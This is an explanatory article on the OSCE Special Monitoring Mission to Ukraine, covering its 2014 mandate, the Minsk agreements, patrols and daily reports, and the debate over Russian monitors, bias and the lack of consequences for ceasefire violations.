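# The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine and the limits of multinational monitors

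## What the OSCE mission was and how it worked

The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine was an unarmed civilian mission that reported on the security situation in Ukraine from March 2014 to March 2022. Its monitors came from more than 40 states. Most of them worked in the regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, which together make up the Donbas, where Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed armed groups faced each other along a front of roughly 500 km. Monitors drove out each day, noted the fire they heard and the weapons they saw, and talked to people who lived near the front. The mission published the results in a daily report. Russia took part in the war, but it also helped negotiate the mission's founding decision, lent monitors, and had to consent to every renewal.

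### The OSCE and its decision of March 2014

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating States, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Canada. Their ambassadors meet in Vienna as the Permanent Council, which decides by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no State objects. Any one State can therefore block a new mission or prevent an existing one from being renewed for another year. One State chairs the OSCE each calendar year, and its foreign minister gives political direction between decisions. A Secretariat in Vienna plans and supports field missions, mainly through its Conflict Prevention Centre.

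Switzerland took over the OSCE chair in January 2014, during mass protests in Kyiv. In late February President Yanukovych left office, Ukraine began to lose control of Crimea to Russia, and the Swiss proposed an observation mission. The talks lasted almost three weeks and stalled several times. In *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's own history of the mission's first five years, two officials recall why Russia agreed. Thomas Greminger, who chaired the Permanent Council, says the Swiss president persuaded Vladimir Putin that a mission could help protect Ukraine's Russian speakers. Lamberto Zannier, then Secretary General, remembers assuring the Russian ambassador that Russians would serve in it, in proportion to Russia's share of the OSCE budget. The accounts are compatible, though both men had a stake in the deal. Kyiv agreed, with German encouragement, to leave the mission's area loosely defined.

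On the evening of Friday 21 March 2014 the council adopted Decision No. 1117. This became the mission's mandate, the term for a decision that sets a mission's tasks, area and duration. The text that the OSCE (2014) published begins by deploying a "mission of international observers" and gives it an aim to pursue "throughout the country". Claus Neukirch, an official of the Conflict Prevention Centre, sets out the tasks in full. As listed by Neukirch (2015), in *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, the mission was to:

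- gather information on the security situation and report on it;
- establish the facts of particular incidents, including alleged breaches of OSCE principles;
- monitor and support respect for human rights, including those of national minorities;
- keep in contact with authorities, civil society, ethnic and religious groups and residents;
- facilitate dialogue on the ground to lower tensions;
- report any restriction on its own freedom of movement, or any other obstacle to its work;
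- co-ordinate with other OSCE bodies and co-operate with the United Nations and the Council of Europe.

The fifth task was unusual because observers on most missions have no authority to step in and calm a situation. The sixth, recording restrictions on freedom of movement, became more important as the war went on. A restriction is any denial, delay or condition that keeps a patrol or device from going somewhere the mandate allows. The council had required the mission to record these restrictions from the first day.

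The mission was also to act under the principles of impartiality and transparency and to have "safe and secure access throughout Ukraine". In a later OSCE statement, Secretary General Helga Schmid took this to mean access without restrictions or conditions.

The phrase "throughout Ukraine" left open whether the mission could work in Crimea. Russia had signed a treaty absorbing the peninsula on 18 March and completed its ratification on the 21st, the day the council adopted the decision. In a news video of the time, *OSCE allowed to enter Ukraine, but access to Crimea remains contentious*, a Western diplomat calls the wording "constructive ambiguity". The states were able to agree because OSCE rules let a state join the consensus and attach an interpretative statement giving its own reading of the decision. The catalogue entry for OSCE's *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117* lists four such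 statements, by Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia.

The OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2021) records the positions the four governments restated when the council renewed the mandate. The United States, citing its 2014 statement, held that the mandate covered all of Ukraine, including Crimea, and that no state might obstruct access there. Canada took "Ukraine" to mean the country as defined by its own constitution, which includes Crimea and the city of Sevastopol. Ukraine said the mandate covered the same area, citing its internationally recognised borders. Russia replied that Crimea had become Russian territory before the mission existed, so the mandate could not apply to it. Russia had used the same wording at the previous renewal (OSCE, 2020), and its envoy Andrey Kelin said in TASS's *OSCE mission has no mandate to work in Crimea* that Russia had held this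 position since the mandate was adopted.

An interpretative statement does not amend the decision it interprets, so all these readings coexisted formally for eight years. But Russia controlled Crimea. None of the ten places the council had named for monitoring teams was there, and in 2021 Ukraine was still asking for the monitors to have access.

### From protests to a ceasefire line

The council had ordered advance teams into Ukraine within 24 hours, and the first staff, OSCE employees on loan from Vienna and other missions, reached Kyiv that weekend. Within a week the mission had monitors in all ten places, and on 22 April it reached its first target of 100. Ambassador Adam Kobieracki of the Conflict Prevention Centre explains in the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Adam Kobieracki* that the founding decision allowed for 400 more monitors and set a six-month term, which the council could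 renew if Ukraine asked. Each renewal therefore needed a request from Kyiv and the consent of all 57 states.

The mission deployed quickly, before its legal protections were in place. Not all governments recognise the OSCE as a legal person, so it depends on a separate memorandum with each host country to protect its staff. Ukraine signed one on 14 April 2014, but it did not take full effect until mid-June. For the first three weeks the mission had no legal capacity to open a bank account or import armoured vehicles, and for the first twelve weeks its monitors had no formal immunity.

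On 6 April crowds stormed government buildings in Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv. Armed groups then took over one town after another in the Donbas, and by summer monitors sent to watch demonstrations were reporting on tanks and rocket artillery. The mission called these groups "armed formations", the land they held "non-government-controlled areas", and the land Ukraine held "government-controlled areas".

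Diplomats tried to stop the fighting in the Trilateral Contact Group, in which Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE negotiated. It produced three texts in the Belarusian capital, collectively the Minsk agreements, and later some supplements. Two senior members of the armed formations initialled the main texts in a personal capacity. The provisions that concerned the monitors were these:

| Text | Date | Matters for the OSCE to monitor |
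|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 5 September 2014 | The ceasefire; the Ukrainian–Russian border; the departure of foreign fighters and their equipment |
| Memorandum | 19 September 2014 | A halt to offensive operations and new minelaying; withdrawal of weapons above 100 mm calibre to at least 15 km from the line on each side |
| Package of Measures | 12 February 2015 | The ceasefire and the heavy-weapons withdrawal, now with verification from the first day and with satellites, drones and radar |
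| Addendum | 29 September 2015 | Withdrawal of tanks, artillery up to 100 mm and mortars up to 120 mm |
| Framework decision on disengagement | 21 September 2016 | The pulling back of troops and equipment from three pilot areas |

Neukirch remarks that the tasks in the first two texts could pass for those of a military peacekeeping force, yet the council never changed the mission's mandate. Ertuğrul Apakan, who led the mission until 2019, insisted that it acted on Decision 1117 alone and could take on a Minsk task only where that decision already covered it. The decision's wording was broad enough for this to work. Keeping it was also convenient, because a new text would have reopened every phrase, including the one about Crimea, to a veto by any of the 57 states.

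The Minsk texts were much less exact than the monitors needed. The clearest example is the contact line, the line between the two forces. A rule that a howitzer must stand 15 km from that line is hard to apply unless everyone agrees where it runs. The signatories drew a 482 km line in September 2014. In January and February 2015 the armed formations captured what remained of Donetsk airport and pushed towards Debaltseve, a road and rail junction, and from then on the signatories disagreed about where the line ran. The OSCE history prints a map with three versions, for September 2014, February 2015 and (as an estimate) July 2017.

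The mission also needed a working definition of a ceasefire violation. It wrote its own internal method, under which monitors counted explosions and bursts of fire, and recorded 401,336 violations in 2017. That figure depends on where the monitors and their cameras were, and the OSCE calls such totals indicative.

The mission could monitor weapons but lacked the information to verify their withdrawal. Monitoring means watching and recording, while verifying means checking whether a reported fact is true. A monitor can record six guns in a storage yard, but to verify that a side has withdrawn its artillery, the monitor also has to know how many guns there were originally and where they stood. Among the Minsk documents, only the Addendum expressly required the sides to hand over this baseline. Apakan asked for it repeatedly, but four years after the Package of Measures neither side had supplied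 it.

The negotiators also left open who the parties to the conflict were and set up no joint body to assign responsibility for a breach. The closest equivalent was the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, which the Ukrainian and Russian presidents agreed to create in September 2014 with about 75 officers from each army. Under later Minsk documents, it was to help keep the ceasefire and respond when someone obstructed the monitors. Nobody settled its terms of reference, the two contingents gradually moved to opposite sides of the line, and the Russian officers left in December 2017.

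### Size, money and staff

At the end of 2014 the mission had 358 monitors. In March 2015 the council authorised up to 1,000 and lengthened the mandate to a year. The number of monitors then settled at around 800, out of a total staff of about 1,400. The first twelve months cost 57.18 million euros, when the rest of the OSCE ran on 142 million a year. For the year to March 2018 the council approved 105.5 million, according to Kyiv Post's *OSCE prolongs monitoring mission Ukraine*.

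The mission was funded partly by assessed contributions, which the OSCE bills to all participating states on a fixed scale, and partly by voluntary contributions. When the mandate was renewed in 2021, the assessed part was 91.3 million euros. Russia asked at the time for further savings and objected to spending on gender and environmental work, which it considered outside the mandate. Canada and the United Kingdom wanted less of the budget to depend on voluntary contributions. The mandate was not renewed again. The OSCE evacuated its staff after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the mandate expired on 31 March.

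Monitors joined by secondment, meaning that governments lent them to the mission. The OSCE could advertise for particular skills, but it chose from the people governments put forward. In the first weeks it picked monitors on their CVs alone and gave them two days of training. Most of the early monitors had worked in human rights or policy. Once ceasefire monitoring became the main task, governments sent more former soldiers and police officers. They also sent few women, and the numbers stayed far from parity despite Apakan's repeated appeals for more.

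All monitors served as unarmed civilians, whatever their earlier careers. According to Neukirch, this meant that the mission could not defend itself, clear mines or pull its people out of crossfire, and a single patrol might mix several languages and very uneven training. He writes that the OSCE accepted these drawbacks because many in the organisation doubted that it could run a peacekeeping force at all, and important delegations wanted no soldiers in the mission. The general view was also that armed groups in the east would tolerate civilians but not troops.

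Ukrainian citizens worked for the mission as interpreters, advisers, drivers and administrators, but these national staff could not serve as monitors. The founding text suggests why, as it provides for international observers supplied by other governments. Impartiality probably mattered too, because a Ukrainian monitor would have been a citizen of one side, answerable to its courts and exposed to pressure from both. The mission had Russian monitors throughout, although the concern about impartiality would seem to exclude them as well. The bar applied only to nationals of the host country. Russia also did not accept that it was a party to the war, and its 2021 statement still referred to an "internal Ukrainian conflict" between Kyiv and the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk.

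The Chair appointed a Chief Monitor to lead the mission. Apakan, a Turkish diplomat, held the post from April 2014 to May 2019, and Halit Çevik, also from Turkey, succeeded him. They directed ten monitoring teams from Kyiv. The two teams in the east became too large for the original design, and at one stage a single team leader managed up to 400 monitors while still relying on Kyiv for guidance. The mission then added a middle layer of patrol hubs, as well as forward patrol bases near the contact line, where monitors lived in rotation. There were ten of these bases by June 2017, but the mission never occupied some of them because it lacked security guarantees.

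The Chair also gave the mission political guidance from outside Ukraine, and some Chairs were more active than others. A senior mission official recalled regular high-level calls from Berlin in 2016, when Germany held the Chair and was also one of the four governments negotiating over the war at the highest level. Apakan also co-ordinated the working group on security in the Minsk talks, where he chaired meetings about the violations his staff counted.

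### From patrol to daily report

The mission carried out 133,923 patrols between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 65 to 70 a day. The two patrols that armed groups seized in May 2014 illustrate their make-up. Each had four monitors, and the eight came from Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. Later patrols near the front travelled in armoured vehicles, sometimes with a paramedic, and monitors who did not speak the local languages relied on an interpreter from the national staff. From the spring of 2014 the mission tried to send the same people to the same area so that the men at the checkpoints would get to know them.

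Patrols went out in daylight because neither side would guarantee their safety after dark, though cameras and drones later did some monitoring at night. A patrol might listen within earshot of a known hotspot, check whether the weapons at a storage site matched the mission's running inventory, or inspect a house after shelling and speak to the family. Many patrols acted more like mediators, arranging a "window of silence", a local truce long enough for engineers to mend a water main or a power line, and then staying to monitor it. From 2017 to 2019 the mission sent 6,700 patrols to support 278 such repair projects.

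Monitors had instructions to record "what they heard and saw", and their entries follow that rule closely. On 11 August 2016 a patrol in Avdiivka, a government-controlled town 17 km north of Donetsk, logged 25 explosions of undetermined type and numerous bursts of small-arms and heavy-machine-gun fire, 3 to 5 km to the south and south-east. Sometimes monitors could record more detail. In October 2014 monitors near Shchastya, north of Luhansk, noted two minutes of incoming sniper shots from a ridge at 10:45 and outgoing machine-gun fire at 15:00.

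These notes went to the monitoring team, then to the head office in Kyiv. Its Reporting and Political Analysis Unit combined them with material from the operations, information-management and human-rights staff and drafted the daily report. The first appeared on 14 April 2014. Other OSCE missions usually reported monthly, and to governments, so a daily public report was new for the organisation. Later reports also included civilian casualties, weapons found where they should not have been and, from early 2015, a list of the places where someone had stopped a patrol that day.

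The mission's draft reports went from Kyiv to Vienna, where the Conflict Prevention Centre and the Chair checked them for clarity and errors. The Chair had to clear each report before it left the OSCE. Formally, a different foreign ministry therefore decided each year what the mission published, beginning with Switzerland's in 2014, followed by those of Serbia, Germany, Austria, Italy and Slovakia. The OSCE says it used this arrangement because the reports were politically sensitive. Delegations in the Permanent Council quoted them against one another, and some complained that the mission watched one side more closely than the other.

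The mission made only some of its reports public. It issued a spot report when something serious happened, and several times a year it published a longer thematic study, often on the hardships of civilians. The weekly reports, which had more analysis, maps of patrol routes and details of obstruction, went only to the participating States. The mission's rule for all its reports was to include every relevant detail it could establish but to avoid attribution, which means stating which side was to blame.

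## Four judgements of the mission

Most of the argument about the mission concerned its use of Russian citizens as monitors and its reports' avoidance of naming the side to blame. Ukrainian officials wanted the Russians out. The mission's leaders answered that without Russia there would have been no mission, and that keeping to the facts protected its work. Russian officials complained that the mission favoured Kyiv. Some analysts who wrote after the full-scale invasion thought the main failing was instead that a side could break the ceasefire without consequences. Several people held more than one of these positions, and even the mission's sharpest critics in the Ukrainian government wanted it to stay.

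### A party to the war should not help monitor it

Pavlo Klimkin was Ukraine's foreign minister for most of the mission's first five years. Kyiv Post quotes him as telling reporters that Russia could not join a possible UN peacekeeping force for the Donbas because it was the aggressor and had in effect occupied the area. He said that only those whom Ukraine and international society could trust should serve. Ukrainian officers reasoned the same way about the OSCE. In June 2015 General Alexander Rozmaznin, deputy head of the armed forces' command centre, suggested recognising Russia as a party to the conflict and excluding its representatives from the mission, according to TASS.

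Paul Niland, a businessman who had long lived in Kyiv, turned this into an argument from consistency in July 2018, in the Atlantic Council's *Russia has no place in the OSCE special monitoring mission in Ukraine*. It has three steps:

1. Ukraine is a party to the war, which is why the mission has no Ukrainian monitors.
2. Russia is also a party to the war.
3. The mission should therefore have no Russian monitors either.

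The first step in Niland's argument is questionable, since the OSCE's bar on host-country nationals would presumably have applied even if Ukraine had been at peace. He could accept this and keep his conclusion, because a Russian monitor patrolling near Donetsk was as exposed to pressure from his own government as a Ukrainian would have been.

The second step seemed obvious in Kyiv but had no formal standing. Mykhailo Samus, a Ukrainian defence analyst, pointed out in UNIAN's *Spies in OSCE Donbas mission* that only Ukraine had officially named Russia an aggressor in the Donbas. If other states had done so, he argued, letting Russia help monitor the conflict would have been nonsense. They had not, so Russia kept the same rights in the OSCE as any other member. In *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021) describe a resulting imbalance in which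 most international organisations treated Ukraine as one of the two sides in the Donbas but did not treat Russia as the other. Moscow could therefore help set the terms of a mission monitoring a war Russia was fighting, which in their view threatened the OSCE's impartiality.

Ukrainian officials also feared that Russian monitors would pass on what they saw. Klimkin said in 2015 that Russian-backed forces had attacked some Ukrainian checkpoints after monitors visited them, as reported in UNIAN's *Klimkin claims of cooperation between some OSCE mission members and militants*. Russians then made up only 23 of nearly 500 observers, but one person with access to a checkpoint is enough to describe it. In July 2018, after the German broadcaster ARD reported that mission files had reached Russian intelligence, Klimkin went much further and said he was sure that every Russian in the mission worked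 for an intelligence service. According to UAWire's *Ukrainian Foreign MInister accuses all Russians in OSCE Special Monitoring Mission*, he added that Ukrainian troops detained patrols only if Russians were in them, because firing began 15 to 20 minutes after such patrols arrived.

Dmytro Tymchuk, who co-ordinated a Ukrainian project called Information Resistance, claimed in *Ukraine Should Insist on Russia's Exclusion from the OSCE Mission* that people from the Russian foreign ministry held key positions in the mission. He asked how its observations could then be fair.

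Anyone who wanted to exclude Russian monitors had to explain how to overcome Russia's veto. Niland accepted that the ordinary rules required Russia's agreement to a mission, and proposed that the OSCE decide without Russia, as it had once done with Yugoslavia. Klimkin's public remarks were more cautious about the mission itself. He called the observers devoted to their work, and in Kyiv Post's *Klimkin capabilities of OSCE SMM in Donbas very limited* he says that having such a mission was more important than having none. If Russia had made its own monitors a condition of consent, he would have had to choose between excluding them and keeping the mission.

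### Russian participation was the price of a mission

The mission's leaders based their judgements on the OSCE's rule of consensus. Alexander Hug, a Swiss lawyer and former army officer, was deputy to the Chief Monitor until October 2018. In Ukrinform's *Alexander Hug, Principal Deputy Chief Monitor of the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission* (2018), he attributes both the mission's existence and its length of stay to consensus. In *The Ukrainian crisis*, Apakan and Wolfgang Sporrer, then a political analyst with the mission and at another time head of its human rights department, argue that anyone who stopped a patrol violated a mandate that all 57 states had approved. Because Russia was one of those states, the mission had grounds to hold Russia to the mandate.

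Consent in Vienna did not guarantee that separatists would accept monitors at a checkpoint in Luhansk. Härtel and his co-authors worry about Russia's influence, but they also say that monitors from Russia and its allies made the mission legitimate in the eyes of the separatists and so helped it do its work. Zannier's recollection that he had promised the Russian ambassador places for Russians also suggests that including them helped the mission. If Moscow needed that promise, Ukraine could not have had the same mission without Russian monitors.

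The OSCE let the Russians in and relied on its procedures to keep them from distorting the results. Hug described these procedures in Washington in November 2017, at a briefing for the U.S. Helsinki Commission, a government body that follows the OSCE's work. According to UNIAN, he said that the United States had the largest contingent, with 66 people, and that EU states supplied between 50% and 60% of the monitors. He also said that patrols always mixed nationalities and that their members had to agree on the patrol's report each evening. In 2015, mission spokesman Michael Bociurkiw had said in UNIAN's *OSCE observers do not give away positions of Ukrainian army* that monitors were trained, signed a code of conduct, kept secrets and worked for the mission, not their home countries.

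On this account, a Russian monitor who wanted to leave a tank out of a report would have had to persuade colleagues who had also seen it. The procedure did less to prevent leaks, since a monitor could agree to an accurate report and still pass on what he had learned. It also gave some leverage to anyone who preferred vague wording, because the others needed his agreement before they could finish for the day.

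The mission's other safeguard was to report facts without drawing conclusions. At the briefing, published as the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Ukraine* (2017), Hug showed pictures of tanks and hidden artillery in areas outside government control, then of guns on the government side, all in places where the Minsk texts forbade them. The daily reports carried such findings in English, Ukrainian and Russian. When he left the job a year later, he said that the mission had no mandate to draw conclusions but that the facts spoke for themselves, including on Russia's participation in the conflict, as quoted in Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *The Facts speak for themselves re Russia's military involvement in Donbas*. The headline of an earlier interview, UNIAN's *Alexander Hug* (2016), suggests what he had in mind. It said the mission had noted a sustained supply of ammunition in areas the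 government did not control, from which a reader could infer the likely source.

Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. In October 2018 the American magazine *Foreign Policy* published a remark by Hug that the OSCE had seen no direct evidence of Russian involvement, then withdrew it because it did not convey what he meant. Klimkin defended Hug's impartiality but thought he should have chosen words that left no room for a pro-Russian reading. Plain facts could also have military value. Härtel and colleagues quote an article in the Ukrainian news outlet *Ukrainska Pravda* suggesting that Hug had provoked an attack in January 2017 by saying publicly that Ukrainian troops had set up new positions near a water filtration station outside Donetsk. They do not endorse the charge. If it were right, the same problem could arise in a mission with no Russian members, since Hug is Swiss and was speaking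 in public.

The mission's defenders also claimed that its presence restrained the violence or at least eased its effects. Sporrer made a modest version of this claim in February 2022, when several governments were withdrawing their monitors. He told Panchenko (2022), in *OSCE Mission Pulls Staff from Eastern Ukraine*, that the mission had reassured civilians because even in bad times someone would see what was happening to them. He also thought that its reports might be the only impartial and reliable source if violence broke out. Ihor Solovey, who headed a Ukrainian government centre for strategic communications, went further and called the mission a very effective control. Without it, in his view, Russia and its allies would find it easier to break the ceasefire and to blame Ukraine for invented crimes.

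Härtel and his co-authors also judge that the mission made a net contribution to de-escalation between 2014 and 2019. They credit its size, continued presence, improving reports and better equipment. They also say that reliable data were scarce, and they draw heavily on press accounts, interviews and articles by OSCE officials. The local truces are probably the most concrete support for their judgement, and *Localized Ceasefires* describes them as critical for repairs and for getting aid through. It is harder to say whether the monitors' presence reduced the fighting more generally, because there was no equivalent conflict without monitors to compare it with.

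### The mission favoured Kyiv

Russia's charge of bias comes in scattered statements, and in 2015 its envoys were defending the mission against Kyiv. Andrey Rudenko, the deputy envoy to the OSCE, told the Permanent Council that April that Ukrainians were spreading slanderous rumours about foreign spies among the monitors. In TASS's *Moscow slams Kiev's accusations of OSCE observers* (2015), he names Klimkin among them and says such talk endangered the observers. Kelin, Rudenko's superior, also defended the mission when he answered Rozmaznin's proposal. He told a Russian television channel that the mission's reports recorded many bombardments by Ukrainian forces, some of which had hit houses and people. He said Kyiv really wanted observers to ignore its army's conduct and watch only the territory of the Donbas. He regretted that international organisations overlooked these findings and repeated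 American accusations against the "militias".

Kelin complained about selective reading, whereas the charge against the mission itself focused on its Ukrainian employees. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), a policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, reports Moscow's allegation that local staff passed sensitive information to the Ukrainian armed forces. Russia also acted on such suspicions before 2022. RFE/RL's *Russia detains OSCE monitor, accuses him of spying for Ukraine* covers one such arrest and notes that Russia had long accused the OSCE of bias. The mission replied that it took the allegation seriously but had no evidence for it.

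This reverses Klimkin's argument. If citizenship of a warring state disqualifies a monitor, it is not obvious why it should be harmless in an interpreter who hears the same conversation. Ukraine could put pressure on its own citizens just as Russia could. The mission also had far more Ukrainian staff than Russian monitors, which helps the Russian side of the comparison. RFE/RL counted 305 Ukrainian staff, and Hug spoke of roughly 400 in 2017, against about two dozen Russian monitors in 2015. But national staff had no say over what a patrol recorded, so the parallel is closer for leaks than for slanted reports.

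A second ground for the charge is the location of the monitors and their cameras. Uneven coverage, which some delegations in Vienna complained of, could plausibly have skewed the record. A monitor on the government side hears shells arrive from the east and sees the damage they do, while damage on the other side may go unrecorded. Maria Zolkina, a Ukrainian political analyst, unintentionally illustrated the problem in 2022 when she told Panchenko that even if the mission worked only in areas under Kyiv's control, it could still report shooting and identify that it came from the other side.

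Extra coverage could also hurt Ukraine. Monitors who moved freely on the government side would find more of its guns in the wrong places, and Kelin readily cited their findings. Friedrich and Mackiewicz agree that the mission put too much emphasis on government-controlled areas, but attribute this to its limited access elsewhere. If they are right, the forces that complained of unfair monitoring caused much of the unfairness by turning monitors away.

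The make-up of the mission gave Moscow a third possible grievance. By Hug's figures, most monitors came from the EU and the United States, and many Western leaders had said they would not lift sanctions on Russia until the Minsk deal was carried out. Officers of the armed formations therefore had some reason to doubt that the monitors were neutral. The formations also seem not to have distinguished the mission from its Ukrainian hosts. When Ukrainian forces captured one of the formations' officers in October 2021, a blockade kept monitors in their Donetsk hotel for a week.

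Even so, Moscow did not want the monitors to leave. In February 2022 Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that the withdrawals by other governments caused serious concern, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Voices Concern Over OSCE Moves to Relocate Ukraine Staff* (2022). She called the mission more necessary than ever and urged its leaders to resist attempts to manipulate it. An unnamed diplomat told Panchenko that Russia relied on the reports as impartial information. Andreas Umland writes less charitably in SCEEUS's *Achievements and Limitations of the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* that Russia wanted a tame mission whose reports did not undermine its account of the war as a civil war. Both may be true, since Russia could have found the reports useful and still wanted them to be milder.

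### Without consequences, staffing mattered little

Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that unarmed civilian monitors can record violations but cannot prevent them, so any restraint has to come from what happens after the report. The Minsk agreements provided for no consequences. Friedrich and Mackiewicz call the lack of a sanctions mechanism, an agreed penalty for breaking the ceasefire, the most dramatic flaw in the arrangement. A former member of the mission told them that the number of recorded violations made no difference without political follow-up.

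They then use this to explain why governments spent so much time on staff and equipment. States that would not punish violations could still pay for more monitors, which let them feel they were acting. By this reasoning, neither a larger mission nor a differently composed one would have stopped the shelling, and either might have done harm by persuading outsiders that someone was dealing with the war and giving residents false hope. Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that the mission inadvertently stabilised a violent status quo, nearly the opposite of what Härtel and his co-authors found. Their brief draws on existing literature and nine interviews with former staff and officials, and they say it is not a full assessment.

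In *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, Verjee (2022) had already listed the mission's inability to attribute responsibility among its main weaknesses, along with a mandate open to different readings. Verjee also criticises the failure to act on violations, and advises future negotiators to agree in advance on mechanisms for imposing consequences. Verjee concedes that naming culprits would probably have made the mission's work harder, but thinks it might still have shown the belligerents that violations had consequences.

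Verjee and Valerie Sticher, a researcher at ETH Zurich, later criticised the habit of counting everything. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, they argue that the total number of explosions gives little indication of which ones mattered, and that technology would help more if monitors directed it at the important violations. Swissinfo reports that they want any future mission to have a clear strategy, be able to attribute violations and use technology in a balanced way.

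Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest either a strong military presence behind the monitors or economic sanctions that take effect automatically once violations pass an agreed threshold. Such sanctions would require someone to determine whose violations had passed it. A mission that did so would be deciding when to penalise Russia, and would test the assumption of Hug and his colleagues that not assigning blame helped keep the monitors in place. The brief calls for these penalties to apply to Russia alone, as the aggressor, but acknowledges that Russia is unlikely to accept a ceasefire more favourable to Ukraine than Minsk was.

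Saying that the reports had no consequences is also a little too strong. Western governments had tied the lifting of sanctions to the Minsk deal, and RFE/RL notes that the daily reports mattered to them for that reason. But the sanctions were a standing penalty for not carrying out the whole agreement. They did not change with the level of fighting from week to week, so they gave a commander no reason to hold fire on a particular night.

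Hug held a similar view. In UNIAN's *OSCE SMM's Alexander Hug* (2017), he discusses the lack of response to the mission's reports and says that any significant change needed political will. He told the Washington briefing that when the sides agreed to stop shooting, as at the start of that school year, the whole line fell quiet within an hour. Apparently the commanders could end the fighting when they wanted to but usually did not, and the monitors could only record this.

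The emphasis on consequences does not commit anyone to accepting Russian monitors either. Friedrich and Mackiewicz, like Niland, conclude that no party to a conflict should contribute staff to its ceasefire mission. They add that excluding Russians would not be enough, because some of their interviewees suspected monitors of other nationalities of informing Moscow too. They still see an advantage in using an organisation to which Russia belongs, even if Russia supplies no monitors, because monitors need security guarantees from both sides.

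### Where the judgements part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much unfairness a mission should tolerate to be present. Much of it depends on five questions of fact.

- Did the nationality of monitors change what the mission produced? Niland and Klimkin need the answer to be yes, through leaks if not through altered reports, while Hug's defence of mixed patrols needs it to be mostly no. In February 2022, after the United States, Britain and Canada had withdrawn their people, a senior Ukrainian official told Panchenko that those who remained were less and less likely to want to see violations. That worry makes sense only if passports mattered after all.
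- Did obstruction blind the mission? If patrols could not reach the places where weapons and fighters were, an honest team would still have produced a lopsided record, and both Kyiv and Moscow would have had grounds to complain.
- Could cameras, drones and satellites make up for the patrols that someone had turned back? Hug told his audience in Washington that the mission used them for exactly this purpose, and also that an armed man with a laser pointer had blinded one of its cameras for two hours.
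- Did silence about blame buy access? The case for fact-only reporting is much weaker if the armed formations shut monitors out anyway. Verjee's case for attribution is weaker if naming a culprit would have ended the patrols.
- Could any monitoring outlast Russia's consent? The mission's leaders treated that consent as the foundation of their work, and Niland thought the OSCE could do without it.

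## Did Russian monitors distort or leak the mission's work?

About one in twenty of the mission's monitors were Russian. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) reports that the mission had 766 monitors in December 2019, of whom 41 were Russian and none Ukrainian. The proportion had hardly changed since October 2015, when Kyiv Post reported 32 Russians out of 591 monitors. A few of the 125 international staff at the head office in Kyiv were also Russian.

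Some Ukrainian officials believed the mission had far more Russians. In the autumn of 2014 Vasyl Budik, an adviser to the defence ministry, told a Ukrainian news site that Russians made up 80 per cent of the mission in Mariupol, a port on the Sea of Azov. He said the mission's own staff there had told him this, and that most of the Russians came from the secret services. Kyiv Post reported that the mission's spokesman replied that exactly one Russian worked in Mariupol. Language may explain some of the confusion, because a soldier who heard someone on a patrol speak Russian could not tell whether that person came from Russia, from another former Soviet state or from the mission's Ukrainian staff.

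Any of the 41 Russian monitors could still harm the mission by falsifying patrol reports or passing information to one of the armies. Even a monitor who did neither might lead people who assumed the worst about Russians to distrust the mission. The quality of the evidence for these harms varies widely, and a safeguard that worked well against one could be useless against another.

### False reports

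There is little public evidence that Russian monitors falsified anything. InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group that investigates Russian military activity, made the most direct allegation in a January 2020 article with a headline about manipulations in the mission's reports. Härtel and colleagues cite the article in a footnote, but only where they mention that Russians served in the mission, and they do not discuss the allegation there. The allegation should count as unverified.

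Patrols were mixed and their members had to agree on a text each evening, which made it hard for one monitor to falsify a report. Someone more senior, in a team office or in Kyiv, could still cut a sentence afterwards. But the daily report was public, so the monitors could check it the next day and complain if their observation was missing.

The mission also had other ways of gathering evidence. After shelling, monitors examined craters to work out the direction of fire, and sometimes used drone images to find the craters and check the damage. Fixed cameras sent images over an encrypted satellite link to a technical centre in Kyiv. By the third quarter of 2019, patrols accounted for only 34 per cent of the weapons the mission found in prohibited places, and drones and satellites for nearly all the rest. The mission could therefore still detect a weapon that a Russian monitor on patrol failed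 to report.

The published findings are also evidence against large-scale distortion in Moscow's favour. Giardullo and colleagues note that in the same quarter, 80 per cent of the weapons the mission found in violation of the withdrawal rules were in non-government-controlled areas. In August and October 2018, the mission reported vehicles, one of them a truck carrying an armoured personnel carrier, crossing between Ukraine and Russia on an unpaved road with no border post, and it released the drone footage.

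Smaller distortions are harder to rule out. A monitor could argue that a vehicle was too far away to identify, or that nobody could be sure what kind of weapon had made a noise. The published totals would not show this. Comparing reports from patrols with and without a Russian member, in the same places and months, might reveal it, but that would require the patrol rosters and the original reports, which the mission did not publish.

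### The arithmetic of a mixed patrol

A simple calculation shows how much protection mixed patrols could give. Suppose the mission had picked two monitors at random from the 766 it had in December 2019. The chance that the first was Russian is 41 in 766. If so, 40 Russians remain among the other 765 monitors, and the chance that both were Russian is

41/766 × 40/765 ≈ 0.0028, or about 0.3 per cent.

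The chance that neither was Russian is 725/766 × 724/765, or about 89.6 per cent. In the remaining 10.4 per cent of cases the patrol includes at least one Russian. The same method gives the figures for larger patrols:

| Monitors on the patrol | All Russian | At least one Russian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0.0007% | 19.8% |
| 6 | below 0.00001% | 28.2% |

Some patrols had six members. Länder-Analysen's *Angriff auf OSZE-Beobachtermission in der "DNR"-kontrollierten Stadt Jasinowata* (2017) reproduces a mission report on an attack at a railway station north-east of Donetsk, where two six-member patrols were on duty. Some of the six may have been paramedics or interpreters rather than monitors, in which case the figures for a smaller patrol apply.

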